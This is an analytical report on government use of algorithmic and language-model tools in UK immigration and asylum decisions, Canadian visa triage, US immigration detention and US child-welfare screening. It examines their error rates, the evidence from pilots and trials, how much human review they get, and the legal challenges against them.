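The Home Office checks a random sample of data from its rules once a year. This may not be often enough, because the records the rules use are unreliable. Even a rule that works perfectly can pick the wrong person if their record is wrong. Kapadia cites a Guardian report that more than 76,000 people had wrong information in Atlas, the department's casework system, after it merged the details of different people.

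The Home Office has had the same problem at the border with Helios, a separate watchlist system, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026). Before Helios, a team corrected mistakes in real time. When the department switched systems in October 2024, staff sent that team 87 correction requests in ten days, but the team could no longer change the records. Staff had instructions to leave personal information out of error reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the wrong record. The Home Office didn't introduce a temporary way to report errors until a year later. Border staff detained people for additional checks because of wrong data, and the regulator reprimanded the department.

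### Whether secrecy stops people gaming the rules

The department withheld parts of the IPIC documents because migrants might use them to get their cases a low priority. The requester replied that knowing what a program recommends does not tell anyone how to change the recommendation, which would require knowing the weights and controlling the facts that the program uses. The ICO upheld the redactions in November 2024 under the lower of two legal standards, which requires only that harm be likely.

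The Home Office's argument for secrecy is reasonable for some details. If migrants knew that enforcement teams were about to concentrate on one town, some would leave. The argument is much weaker for a list of the actions that IPIC can recommend, and it hardly applies to acceptance rates or error rates, which would help outside researchers but not people avoiding removal. The department also said that staff consider the same factors when they work without IPIC, so the secrecy partly protects an enforcement policy that would exist anyway.

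### The tool that reviews ankle tags

The Home Office uses the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool for people on immigration bail whom it tracks by satellite. Officials review each person's monitoring every three months, and the tool recommends either keeping the ankle tag or changing to a portable device that requires a fingerprint or other biometric check several times a day. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* cites Home Office figures showing more than 1,700 such reviews in 80 days in 2023.

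This tool's output is much closer to a formal decision than IPIC's list is. The tool calculates a "harm score", which sets the minimum time someone must wear the ankle tag before switching to the other device. Reviewers can accept or reject the recommendation but, according to Privacy International, have no wider discretion. If the group is right that nobody meaningfully reviews the score, the calculation alone determines how many months a person spends in an ankle tag.

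There may also be a feedback loop. Under an unpublished policy, any loss of contact with the tag seems to count as a breach of bail, and the tool uses breaches to assess compliance. A flat battery could therefore keep a person tagged for longer, giving the battery more chances to go flat. The wearer would have trouble objecting to the policy without having seen it.

### The complaint of August 2025

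On 18 August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about both tools. It argues that the Home Office did not properly tell people how it used their data, reused information collected for other purposes, and had not shown that it needed to process so much of it. It says the department relied on IPIC's data protection assessment for the tagging tool instead of doing a separate one. It also argues that some decisions may in effect be fully automated. The group says that filtering by nationality could be direct discrimination, and that using associations data could disadvantage communities that the police already watch more closely.

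Privacy International, a campaign group, wants the ICO to order the Home Office to stop using both tools, or at least to make them lawful. The group's arguments draw on incomplete documents, and it often writes that the tools "appear" or "seem" to work in a certain way. In a 2024 freedom of information ruling, the ICO had already accepted that IPIC involves no automated decisions and no profiling, but it did not test how officials behave. The person who brought that case maintained that the Home Office itself regarded the tool as profiling with a significant effect on people.

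Computer Weekly reported that the ICO was investigating. Privacy International's page on the case, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, listed no outcome in May 2026. In October, *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the Open Rights Group (Chiusi, 2026), still included IPIC among the tools that the Home Office was trying out or using, alongside software that summarises asylum interviews. The Home Office has updated its immigration privacy notice twice since the complaint, but neither entry in the change log of its *Borders, immigration and citizenship* (2018) mentions automated tools.

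An earlier complaint by the same group suggests how long this may take. The ICO began talks with the Home Office in August 2022 about a pilot scheme to tag up to 600 migrants. The ICO (2024) issued an enforcement notice and a warning 19 months later, in March 2024, because the department had not properly assessed how intrusive the tagging was. The new complaint will be 19 months old in March 2027. The ICO also triages the complaints it receives, and in June 2026 critics threatened to sue it over its triage process, which they compared to a "digital bin" (Computer Weekly, *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints*, 2026).

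A successful challenge may also change less than it seems to. The Home Office stopped tagging people who arrived by small boat, but Privacy International's *Analysis of the Disclosures following the ICO Enforcement Notice on GPS Tagging* found that officials could still access the data they had collected, and that the department's new policies still did not follow the regulator's advice.

### Canada's triage can approve but not refuse

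Canada's immigration department began sorting online visitor visa applications from China and India by computer in 2018, and extended the system in January 2022 to all visitor visa applications made from abroad. According to the department's published impact assessment, the system uses rules derived from past decisions and rules written by experienced officers. It cannot refuse an application or recommend a refusal, but in the simplest cases it can approve eligibility, which mainly means accepting that the applicant is a genuine visitor who will leave. An officer still checks for security, criminal and health problems before issuing the visa. All other applications go to an officer, who decides eligibility in the usual way.

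This limits the damage from errors. A British applicant wrongly rated red faced an official who had been told to expect a problem. A Canadian applicant whom the program wrongly passes over should get the ordinary procedure, though the officer might still guess that the file was queued because it was not simple enough to approve.

A tool that can only help individual applicants can still put a group at a disadvantage. Suppose officers wrongly refuse 5% of the qualified applicants they review. If the program approves the eligibility of 60% of qualified applicants from one country, officers review the other 40% and wrongly refuse 2% of the whole group. If it approves only 20% from another country, officers review 80% and wrongly refuse 4%. Qualified applicants from the second country are then wrongly refused at twice the rate, even though human officers make all of those refusals. Rules learned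 from past decisions could produce this pattern if officers had previously been stricter with applicants from the second country.

### The American assessment that stopped recommending release

By 2013, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using a tool nationwide, the Risk Classification Assessment, to help decide whether to detain someone during deportation proceedings. It scored the danger the person posed to the public and the risk that they would abscond. It could recommend detention or release, or leave the choice to a supervisor, and officers could overrule it.

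Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had changed the program in 2017 so that it no longer recommended release for anyone. A low score could still go into the record, but without a recommendation for release. The political scientist Robert Koulish, who studied ICE's data, found that earlier revisions had already made the program harsher.

Court records in *Velesaca v Decker*, a federal case in New York, showed that the local office released about 47% of the people it assessed as low-risk between 2013 and June 2017, but only about 3% from then until September 2019. In March 2020 the judge ordered the office to stop denying release as a matter of policy and to assess people individually. The software does not fully explain the fall, since officers could always overrule it and the office's policy had become stricter at the same time. But after the tool changed, an officer who wanted to release someone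 had to do so without a recommendation.

This happened because someone removed an option from the program, not because of a feedback loop or a fault in the training data. Detainees could not have noticed, because a person who receives a recommendation to detain isn't told that the program can make no other kind. Lawyers and journalists found out from records covering thousands of cases. Canada publishes an assessment, which makes such a change easier to discover, even though the detailed triage rules stay secret. In Britain, the Home Office could say which actions IPIC can recommend, including whether "take no action" is one of them, without revealing how it ranks cases.

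## Summarising asylum interviews with a language model

The Home Office also uses two language-model tools in asylum cases. They write part of what a caseworker reads before deciding whether to grant someone protection in Britain. Unlike IPIC, they do not rank people, nor do they score them. Because the summaries are part of preparing the file, a claimant cannot appeal against them, only against a refusal.

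Asylum Case Summarisation turns the transcript of an asylum interview, which can run to 50 pages or more, into a short document. Asylum Policy Search answers caseworkers' typed questions about a country, like a chatbot, using the department's own policy notes and research on that country. Both tools run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. That model dates from 2024, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of newer models. Both tools write new text instead of displaying passages from the source, so they can leave things out or change them.

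### How a summary could affect whether an official believes someone

Asylum claimants can seldom prove their story with documents. The result therefore depends disproportionately on their testimony and whether an official believes it, according to Verfassungsblog's *What “Real Risk” Means For AI-Assisted Refugee Status Determination* (2025).

Dawit Bekele is an invented claimant from Ethiopia who says the police detained him for handing out opposition leaflets. The table compares three of his answers with a summary, which is also invented.

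| Page | Transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Police arrested him in Meskerem 2014. The interpreter adds that this is the Ethiopian calendar and means September 2021. | Arrested in 2014 |
| 23 | He got a passport in 2019 without difficulty. | Got a passport in 2019 without difficulty |
| 41 | He did not mention the arrest when he reached Britain because an officer told him to keep his answers short. | Nothing |

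The caseworker reads the summary first. It describes a man who was in trouble with the police in 2014, yet got a passport from the same government five years later and kept quiet about his arrest when he reached safety. The passport and the silence both count against him. According to the transcript, he got the passport two years before the arrest, and he explained why he had not mentioned the arrest.

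The caseworker then reads the transcript, already doubting the story. The "2014" on page 9 seems to confirm the summary, and the caseworker can easily skim past the interpreter's remark. The caseworker then asks the search tool whether ordinary opposition supporters are in danger. Suppose that, according to the country note, they generally are not, unless the police have detained them before. If the tool's answer leaves out this exception, a caseworker who no longer believes the applicant was detained has little reason to look for it.

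Bekele's refusal letter gives inconsistent dates as a reason. His lawyer may find the interpreter's remark and win on appeal. But Bekele has never seen the summary, so the caseworker will appear to have misread the transcript. A manager checking the decision would probably think the same, and nobody would report a fault in the tool.

### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tested both tools on a small scale and published the results in its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

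| | Summary tool | Search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June, September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

Caseworkers with the summary tool took 32% less time to review transcripts, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The search tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 when writing the decision. These figures are only indicative, because staff recorded their own times and the department chose available offices rather than typical ones.

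Most users who answered the survey after the first phase liked the summaries. Only 26 people responded, of whom 77% said that a summary helped them understand the case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using the tool, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. Six caseworkers (23%) were not fully confident in the information it gave. The department discarded the survey from the second phase because only six of 45 people replied. Of the 39 who answered the search tool's survey, 79% were confident that it represented the country notes accurately, and 54% would continue using it.

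Some caseworkers complained that the summaries lacked page references to the transcript, which the designers had left out to keep the pilot technically simple. With references, Bekele's caseworker could have gone straight to the interpreter's remark on page 9. They would not have helped with an explanation on page 41, because the summary omitted it.

Technical specialists checked each summary for accuracy before any caseworker saw it. They removed 9% of them for being wrong or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The pilot therefore could not show how caseworkers would cope with bad summaries.

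### Whether the pilots could have detected worse decisions

The department reviewed a sample of decisions from each group and found that similar proportions passed. It concluded that the summary tool "did not impact on decision quality". It did not publish the size of the sample, but even a review of every logged case would have missed quite large effects.

The borders inspectorate's figures give a baseline. In the year to March 2025, routine checks rated 51% of asylum decisions satisfactory, and 7% as unsatisfactory and probably wrong, according to Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*. The other 42% had serious errors but probably the right outcome. With about half of decisions satisfactory, the smallest difference that a comparison of 334 and 95 cases has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual level of statistical significance, is:

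2.8 × √(0.25 ÷ 334 + 0.25 ÷ 95) = 16 percentage points

The pilot would probably have missed a fall in the satisfactory share from 51% to 40%. If reviewers looked at only 50 decisions from each group, the smallest difference they could reliably detect was 28 percentage points. For the search tool, which had more cases in its comparison group, the smallest detectable difference was 13 points if they looked at every decision.

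Wrong decisions are rarer, so a change in their rate is even harder to detect. If the summaries had doubled the share of wrong decisions from 7% to 14%, a review of all 429 cases would have had a less than even chance of detecting the increase. Detecting a rise from 7% to 9% would take about 2,900 reviewed decisions in each group.

That number is feasible, since the department's routine checks already cover about 3,000 decisions a year. The department could have given the tool to about half of its 15 main decision-making units first. A year of routine checks would then have had a good chance of detecting a rise from 7% to about 10%. Instead, the department gave the tool to every asylum caseworker in April 2026.

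The Home Office acknowledged some of these limits. It said the numbers were too small to test for different effects on most groups of claimants, and recommended a full evaluation after deployment. It also asked caseworkers whether they relied too much on the summaries. None of those interviewed thought a summary had influenced their decisions, but people are poor judges of what influences them, and Bekele's caseworker would also have reported no influence.

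### What the live checks found

All asylum caseworkers had the search tool by July 2025. The summary tool became operational on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer from the minister then responsible for asylum. When an MP asked about error rates earlier that month, Norris gave the pilot's figures.

Specialists now check a small sample of summaries instead of approving each one before a caseworker uses it. A freedom of information request revealed the results of these checks. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that of 203 summaries, 139 passed and 45 failed, a failure rate of 22%. If the sample was random, the true rate was probably between 16% and 28%. The other 19 summaries are unexplained. If they had all failed too, the rate would be 32%.

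Summaries that fail or that someone flags go to a second review. The second reviewers checked 56 and failed 30, or 15% of the original 203. Open Rights Group gives both percentages, according to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. If the second review overrules the first, 15% is the better estimate of the share of summaries that were unfit for use.

Both figures are higher than the pilot's 9%, but this does not prove that the tool got worse, because the specialists applied different tests. In the pilot, they removed summaries that were inaccurate or missing information. In live use, a summary fails only if reviewers find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for consistency, meaning factual agreement with the interview. They also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but Illingworth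 points out that a low relevance score cannot make a summary fail.

The wrong year in Bekele's summary should lower its consistency score. The missing explanation might not matter if the reviewer found the rest a useful introduction to the case. The live test therefore seems more lenient about omissions than the pilot's, and the true share of summaries with an important gap could be above 22%.

### How many summaries nobody checked

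Open Rights Group states that the Home Office checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. This figure is an estimate because the department has not published the number of summaries. It is based on about 70,000 cases, or four months at an average of 17,515 asylum cases a month.

The real share was probably higher, because the tool was live for only about three months of that period and some cases end without an interview. Britain recorded 160,077 asylum outcomes in 2025, including 18,353 withdrawn claims and 6,573 administrative outcomes, according to *Regular procedure* in AIDA, a database on European asylum systems. Excluding those two groups leaves about 11,300 decisions a month. At that pace, caseworkers would have needed about 35,000 summaries by the end of July, and 203 is 0.6% of that. If the number of decisions has fallen as sharply as Open Rights Group calculates,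 the share is about 1%.

The 22% figure can be reliable even though the specialists checked only a small share of the summaries, because the precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on its size. But checking so few does almost nothing to protect claimants. If there were 35,000 summaries and 22% were bad enough to fail, caseworkers received about 7,700 bad summaries, and the first check found 45 of them. If one bad summary in a hundred changed the outcome of a claim, that would be 77 people in three months. Nobody has measured the real proportion, which matters most for judging the harm.

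Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. This low number suggests that caseworkers either seldom notice the faults that specialists find or seldom report them. It does not measure the summaries' quality, because people rarely use such channels.

The search tool now gets even less scrutiny. In April 2026 Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing it, but his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that the testing had stopped, according to EIN. The department logs every question caseworkers ask, so an auditor could still compare a sample of answers with the country notes.

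### Whether reading the transcript is enough protection

The Home Office says in its defence that people decide asylum claims and the tools only assist them. Norris said that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding, and that regular quality checks cover whether they have considered every document. *Asylum*, another Home Office written answer, says the department gave caseworkers comprehensive training on the search tool. If caseworkers do read all the evidence, a faulty summary should do little harm.

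A caseworker can read a transcript without checking the summary against it. In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, Alsherif and Deen (2026) report that caseworkers do not have to verify the tools' output against the original material. They argue that a final human signature is inadequate protection when the model has already shaped the information the human sees. They also criticise the training, for which a minister cited a general course called "AI for all".

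The time savings are also awkward for the department, because caseworkers saved the 23 minutes by spending less time reviewing the transcript. Illingworth concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. That is a little too strong, because someone who already knows the outline of a story may read the full version faster without skipping anything. Many caseworkers also conduct the interview themselves and may need only a reminder. In a July 2025 survey by the borders inspectorate, included in Tuckett's report, 73% said that their unit always or often had the interviewer go on to decide the claim.

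This protection weakens when a file passes to another caseworker, as many must because turnover is high. Between April 2024 and May 2025, caseworkers left at an annual rate of 42%, typically after about 11 months in the job. Those who remain are also in a hurry. Of the 252 caseworkers who answered the survey, 84% said that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, and 2% said quality. Caseworkers are most tempted to use a summary when they have never met the claimant and are behind on a target.

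In March 2026 three barristers argued that parts of the arrangement were probably unlawful. Their advice, Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), accepts that AI may bring benefits such as lower costs. But because the tools create new text, the barristers wrote, they "funnel, filter and regurgitate important facts" on which the legal decision depends. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* sets out their main arguments:

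- Officials must consider all relevant evidence, and may fail to do so if they rely on a summary.
- A wrong summary can lead to a decision based on a material error of fact.
- The department may not have made the enquiries that the law requires before using the tools, for example into bias or into whether it could save as much time without AI.
- Fairness requires the department to tell claimants that it uses AI and to give them the output.

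The opinion is advice that a campaign group commissioned, not a court ruling. Its first two arguments also depend on what happened in the individual case, and a caseworker who read the whole transcript carefully would have a good answer to them. The argument about disclosure, however, applies no matter how carefully the caseworker reads.

It is also the most practical of the four. Claimants may correct the record of their interview but cannot see the summary, although they are the people most likely to notice an omission. Turley wrote in August that the department does not specifically tell claimants about the AI. Home Office ministers have said that the department never released such details of its process and that AI has not changed this. Claimants don't receive a caseworker's private notes either, as the department could point out, but a caseworker has to read the interview to write notes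 on it, and one who is given a summary may not have read it. Sending Bekele a copy and giving him a week to reply would probably have exposed both errors, with only a short delay. Whether the law treats preparing a summary as part of a decision is a separate question.

The Home Office has also published little that would let outsiders judge the tools. According to Open Rights Group, it has withheld the instructions it gives the summary model and released its data protection assessments only in redacted form. It says it has completed equality assessments, but it had not published any as of June 2026, according to Alsherif and Deen. Neither tool is on the government's register of algorithms. Illingworth quotes the department as saying that development began before registration became compulsory and that it is completing the entries retrospectively.

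### How much time the tools can save

Open Rights Group doubts that the tools have made the system faster. According to EIN, the group calculated that monthly asylum decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. But the tools are very unlikely to have caused a change that large in either direction.

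If both pilot results held up, the tools would save an hour per case. At 11,300 decisions a month, that equals the work of about 75 full-time employees, assuming each works 150 hours a month. The staff turnover figures imply a workforce of roughly 2,000 caseworkers, so the tools would free less than 4% of their time. This saving is worthwhile, but errors could easily cancel it out. If a wrong date in a summary leads to a refusal that is overturned on appeal, the appeal takes many hours of other people's work, and the applicant waits months for the right decision.

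### What the inspector found

The chief inspector of borders and immigration, John Tuckett, devoted one paragraph to AI in his report on asylum casework, which covered June to December 2025, before the summary tool's full launch. He said the use of AI was in its infancy and found that the search tool's effectiveness and reliability "varied". In the inspectorate's July 2025 survey, run under his predecessor, 95 of the 252 caseworkers had used the search tool and only six had used the summary tool. Among those who gave an opinion on AI tools, about half agreed that the information was accurate and relevant, and 40% thought the tools had made them more productive.

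The inspectors also found that some staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, although the department does not allow Copilot for either purpose. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. The department can reasonably argue for providing an approved tool, since overworked staff may otherwise use one that nobody monitors. It is developing another tool to help caseworkers write letters, according to Norris (2025) in *Asylum*.

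Tuckett's wider findings suggest that mistakes caused by summaries would be hard to trace. After the Home Office moved its casework to Atlas, it could not send decision-making units data on the outcomes of asylum appeals. A caseworker might therefore never learn that their refusal had been overturned, let alone that a summary had contributed to the original decision.

By October 2026 no independent inspection of the two tools had taken place, and Open Rights Group called on the Home Office to request one. ICIBI's *current inspections* lists a related inspection, already begun, of the unit that reviews some refusals before an appeal. In 2024, 74% of the refusals that this unit withdrew had been wrong or partly flawed. If its reviewers compared the summary with the transcript in such cases, they could start to find out how often an error in the summary led to an error in the refusal.

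### Summaries in the tribunal

A refused claimant who appeals may encounter AI again. Immigration judges have been trained on a restricted version of Copilot and are allowed to use it, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. Copilot can outline a case, summarise the evidence, build a timeline and list the points in dispute. The tribunal has a record backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals, and judges must deliver a decision within two weeks of a hearing.

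Barristers and AI experts warn that the models are unreliable. The courts service replies that the tool mainly transcribes what judges dictate and plays no part in weighing evidence. Judges may not use it for analysis and remain solely responsible for their rulings. But a timeline can affect the ruling when a case depends on dates. If the judge's timeline also put Bekele's arrest in 2014, it would seem to confirm the Home Office's mistake, although both errors came from the same line of the transcript. Bekele would be better protected than at the first stage, because he could see the reasons for the refusal and his lawyer could point to page 9 at the hearing.

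Judges can also use the tool to check whether a draft they have written leaves out any evidence or arguments. Verfassungsblog's contributors favour a similar role for AI in asylum cases, where it would prompt officials to consider things they often overlook. The Home Office could have a model compare each draft refusal with the transcript and list any explanations the caseworker had not addressed. That way, the caseworker would form a view of the claimant before seeing the model's output. If the model missed the explanation on page 41, Bekele would be in much the same position as if the department had not used the model.

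## Scoring calls about children, and what officials do with algorithmic advice

The Home Office relies on caseworkers to catch mistakes in AI summaries but has not measured how often they do. A fault in a risk model let researchers measure something similar in real cases in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. The county has used the model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, since August 2016 to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A randomised trial in Colorado later tested whether a similar tool makes children safer.

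### From a phone call to a score

The county's hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). State law requires an investigation whenever an allegation meets the legal definition of abuse. The other reports, about 85%, mostly concern neglect, ranging from poor hygiene to a parent's drug use. A worker called a screener recommends whether to investigate these reports, and a supervisor approves the recommendation.

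Before 2016 screeners relied on the call itself and on what they found in the county's linked records, which cover earlier child protection cases, arrests and other public services. They had little guidance on how to weigh this information, and the county could not tell whether they had looked at it. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, describe the procedure since then:

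1. The screener reviews the allegation and the family's history, then runs the tool.
2. For each child in the household, the model estimates the probability that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. Race is not one of the inputs.
3. The program turns each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and displays only the highest score in the household.
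4. If that score is above 17 and there is a child aged 16 or under, the screener sees a high-risk notice instead of a number. The county then investigates unless a supervisor agrees not to. If the score is low and there are no young children, a notice recommends no investigation, but the screener can depart from it without special approval.
5. If the county investigates, a different worker visits the home without seeing the score.

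Disagreeing with a high-risk notice therefore takes more effort than agreeing with it, as it does in the Home Office's IPIC program. Choosing to investigate is triage, and the formal decision comes later, if a court orders a child's removal.

### Why predicting removal differs from predicting abuse

The county knows which children it has removed from home, but not which children were abused. A removal happens only if somebody reports the family, the agency investigates and a court agrees. A child whose abuse nobody notices therefore appears in the training data as safe, while a child removed by mistake appears as having been in danger.

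Suppose a teacher reports two hungry, unwashed six-year-olds from different families. One mother has been through a county drug programme and has been reported for neglect before. The other paid for private treatment and moved from another state last month. The first child is likely to get a much higher score, even if the two homes are equally bad, because the county has more records on that family.

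Lipsky's feedback loop can arise here too, if investigators have removed children from poor families more readily than from others. But the scores do seem to partly reflect danger. In the Colorado trial, children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment, even though the developers had no hospital records when they built the model.

### When the tool displayed the wrong score

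After the tool launched in Allegheny, some of its database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the model worked from incomplete family histories. Most displayed scores were still close to the correct ones, but some were far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses data on 11,802 reports to compare the displayed scores with recalculated ones and examine what the workers did.

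The workers took the tool into account. Among families whose correct score was at the high-risk level, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards, while the overall rate stayed around 45%. But they did not follow the displayed score blindly. When it was between 11 and 15, they investigated about 30% of families whose score was correct or too high, and almost 60% of those whose score was too low.

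These extra investigations seem to have been justified. Investigators opened a case for services in more than half of the families they visited whose scores were mistakenly low, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated overscored families about as often as correctly scored ones. When the tool displayed a high-risk notice, they investigated 66% of families overall and 57% of those flagged by mistake. An investigation meant that an official visited the home, though some of the families flagged by mistake had fairly high correct scores and might have had a visit anyway.

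A "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from what the model should have displayed. The workers could look up records the program had failed to count, so they were well placed to catch this kind of error. The study does not show how often they would catch a correctly calculated score that was misleading about the family.

### The racial gap with and without the workers

In 2022 Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' choices with those the tool would have made alone. The county then told them that its own analysis used a different dataset, and sent them new data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table gives the corrected shares of children investigated when staff had a choice. Its last row is hypothetical because the tool has never decided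 alone.

| Who chooses | Black children | White children | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Relying on the tool alone would have meant investigating more children of both races than the county did, which accounts for some of the larger absolute gap between their investigation rates. But the relative gap would have been larger too, with Black children 36% more likely than white children to be investigated, compared with 16% when workers used the tool. This may be partly because reports involving Black children tend to list more children, and the tool uses the highest score in the household.

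The correction reversed another result. In the original analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than the workers (51.0% versus 46.5%). With the new data, it was less accurate (48.4% versus 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

On these figures, the tool hardly changed the gap in the workers' own choices. Rittenhouse and colleagues found a larger effect using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, workers were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child, and the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. The reduction was largest among the reports with the highest scores, which the county investigates by default.

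The two results are compatible, although the first seems to favour giving workers discretion and the second to favour limiting it. The racial gap was smaller when workers used the tool than when they worked without it, and smaller than the tool alone would have produced.

The second study calls for caution because Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to build the tool, and because the overall gap widened again in later years, although the improvement among high-scoring families lasted. The study also found that the county missed fewer serious cases. Before the tool was introduced, 1.50% of reports involving white children and 3.02% of those involving Black children were not investigated but were followed by the child's removal from home within six months. Afterwards the figures were 1.17% and 2.70%.

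### The randomised trial in Colorado

Researchers using a before-and-after comparison can mistake some other change for the effect of a tool. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) avoided this problem by running a randomised trial in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022.

The tool came from the research centre that had developed Allegheny's, and it also produced a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal within two years. It did not use race or the allegation in the current call. Each weekday morning, teams of about five workers went through the new reports. One person read the allegation aloud, others looked up records, and someone checked the tool. It displayed scores for only some families, chosen at random, and a family reported again stayed in the same group. The team then talked until everyone agreed on what to do. No score triggered an investigation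 by default.

The trial covered 4,681 children. To measure harm, Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records, which did not depend on the agency's judgement. They combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment into one index. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect.

| Outcome | Average without score | Change with score | p-value |
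|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.05 | 0.046 |
| High-priority admissions per child | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits per child | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Visits linked to drugs or alcohol, per child | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Visits with a maltreatment diagnosis, per child | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
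| Visits for assault or self-harm, per child | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |

Injury admissions fell by about 34 for every 1,000 children. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 43% reduction to a 2% increase, so the true effect could be large or close to nothing. The share of children with extreme harm (the worst 1% of the whole sample) fell by 60%, or about 20 children.

The statistical evidence is good but not overwhelming. All six kinds of visit fell, but none significantly at the usual 5% level. Grimon and Mills registered the six in advance, but not their method of combining them or their analysis of extreme harm. One alternative count of the visits gave a p-value of 0.100. On the other hand, total hospital visits did not fall significantly, so families were probably not just avoiding hospitals. Children whose scores should have appeared but did not, because the tool was temporarily unavailable,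 also saw no benefit.

With the tool, the teams chose different children to investigate from among those with similar scores. They still investigated about 30% of reports, and the rate for high-scoring children hardly changed. Without the tool, investigators found injuries on 6% of the children they visited, and with it they found injuries on about 11%. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also had less harm later when the teams used the tool, which suggests that the teams had become better at telling who was safe.

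The meeting notes offer a possible explanation. When teams could see a score, they wrote more about siblings, custody and what was new in the family's situation. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams from piecing together the family's past, so they could concentrate on the current call. Almost all of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes contained words like "unclear". This explanation fits the results, but the changes in the notes were small, around four percentage points for each topic. Another possibility is that seeing any score, high or low, reminded teams to consider the family's history.

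Grimon and Mills estimated that simply investigating the cases with the highest scores would have had no advantage over the teams' decisions, even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm. The trial could not test this directly, because the law requires some investigations whatever the score. Following the scores would also have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children.

The results on race are much less certain. Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, while with it the rates were similar. But there were only 170 Black children in the trial, and some comparisons involved groups as small as 23. The tool also seemed to reduce differences in harm between demographic groups, but not by a statistically significant amount. Grimon and Mills had reported a highly significant result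 in an earlier version of the paper, but they traced it to a problem with a software command and corrected it.

This tool has stronger evidence than any other triage or screening tool described so far. The Dutch, British and Amsterdam evaluations mostly compared a model's output with officials' own findings, whereas this trial tracked what happened to people afterwards. It suggests that automated triage can prevent serious harm without investigating more families. The tool was also cheap, at about $280,000 over two years. However, the trial did not measure the distress of the parents who were investigated, and it took place in a single, mostly white county where officials decide in groups whether to investigate. A second trial in a county more like Allegheny would be very valuable.

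### The criticisms and the county's replies

Critics of the Allegheny tool object to more than its scoring errors. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) discusses researchers' arguments that the child protection system can itself endanger families through excessive surveillance and arbitrary decisions, and that tools trained on its records reproduce those decisions. Richard Wexler of the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform told MuckRock that with such tools "you have magnified the bias". MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports* also cites an independent evaluation from 2019, which found that accuracy had improved for the children the county investigated but may have fallen slightly for those it did not.

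The county's main reply is that the alternative is worse. Erin Dalton, who directs its Department of Human Services (DHS), said that nobody should have to make around 15,000 of these choices a year "with incredibly imperfect information", according to NCJA, a criminal justice association. An older web page, Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, reports that before 2016 staff declined to investigate 27% of the highest-risk cases and investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones. "Risk" here presumably means the model's own score, in which case the figures show only that staff decisions differed from scores the staff had never seen.

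Many places without a trained model still use a scoring method. Allegheny County DHS (2024) notes that about two-thirds of US states use a version of Structured Decision Making, in which workers fill in a risk assessment by hand. A fair comparison would therefore test trained models against these forms as well as against unaided judgement.

The county's answer to the complaint about secrecy is weaker. Families and their lawyers are not allowed to see the scores, according to an Associated Press investigation published by the Pulitzer Center. The need to keep the score from investigators does not explain why a parent could not see it after the investigation ended. Medical Xpress (2022) reported that Larimer County, Colorado, planned to share scores with families if it adopted its own tool, and that a manager there called withholding them unethical.

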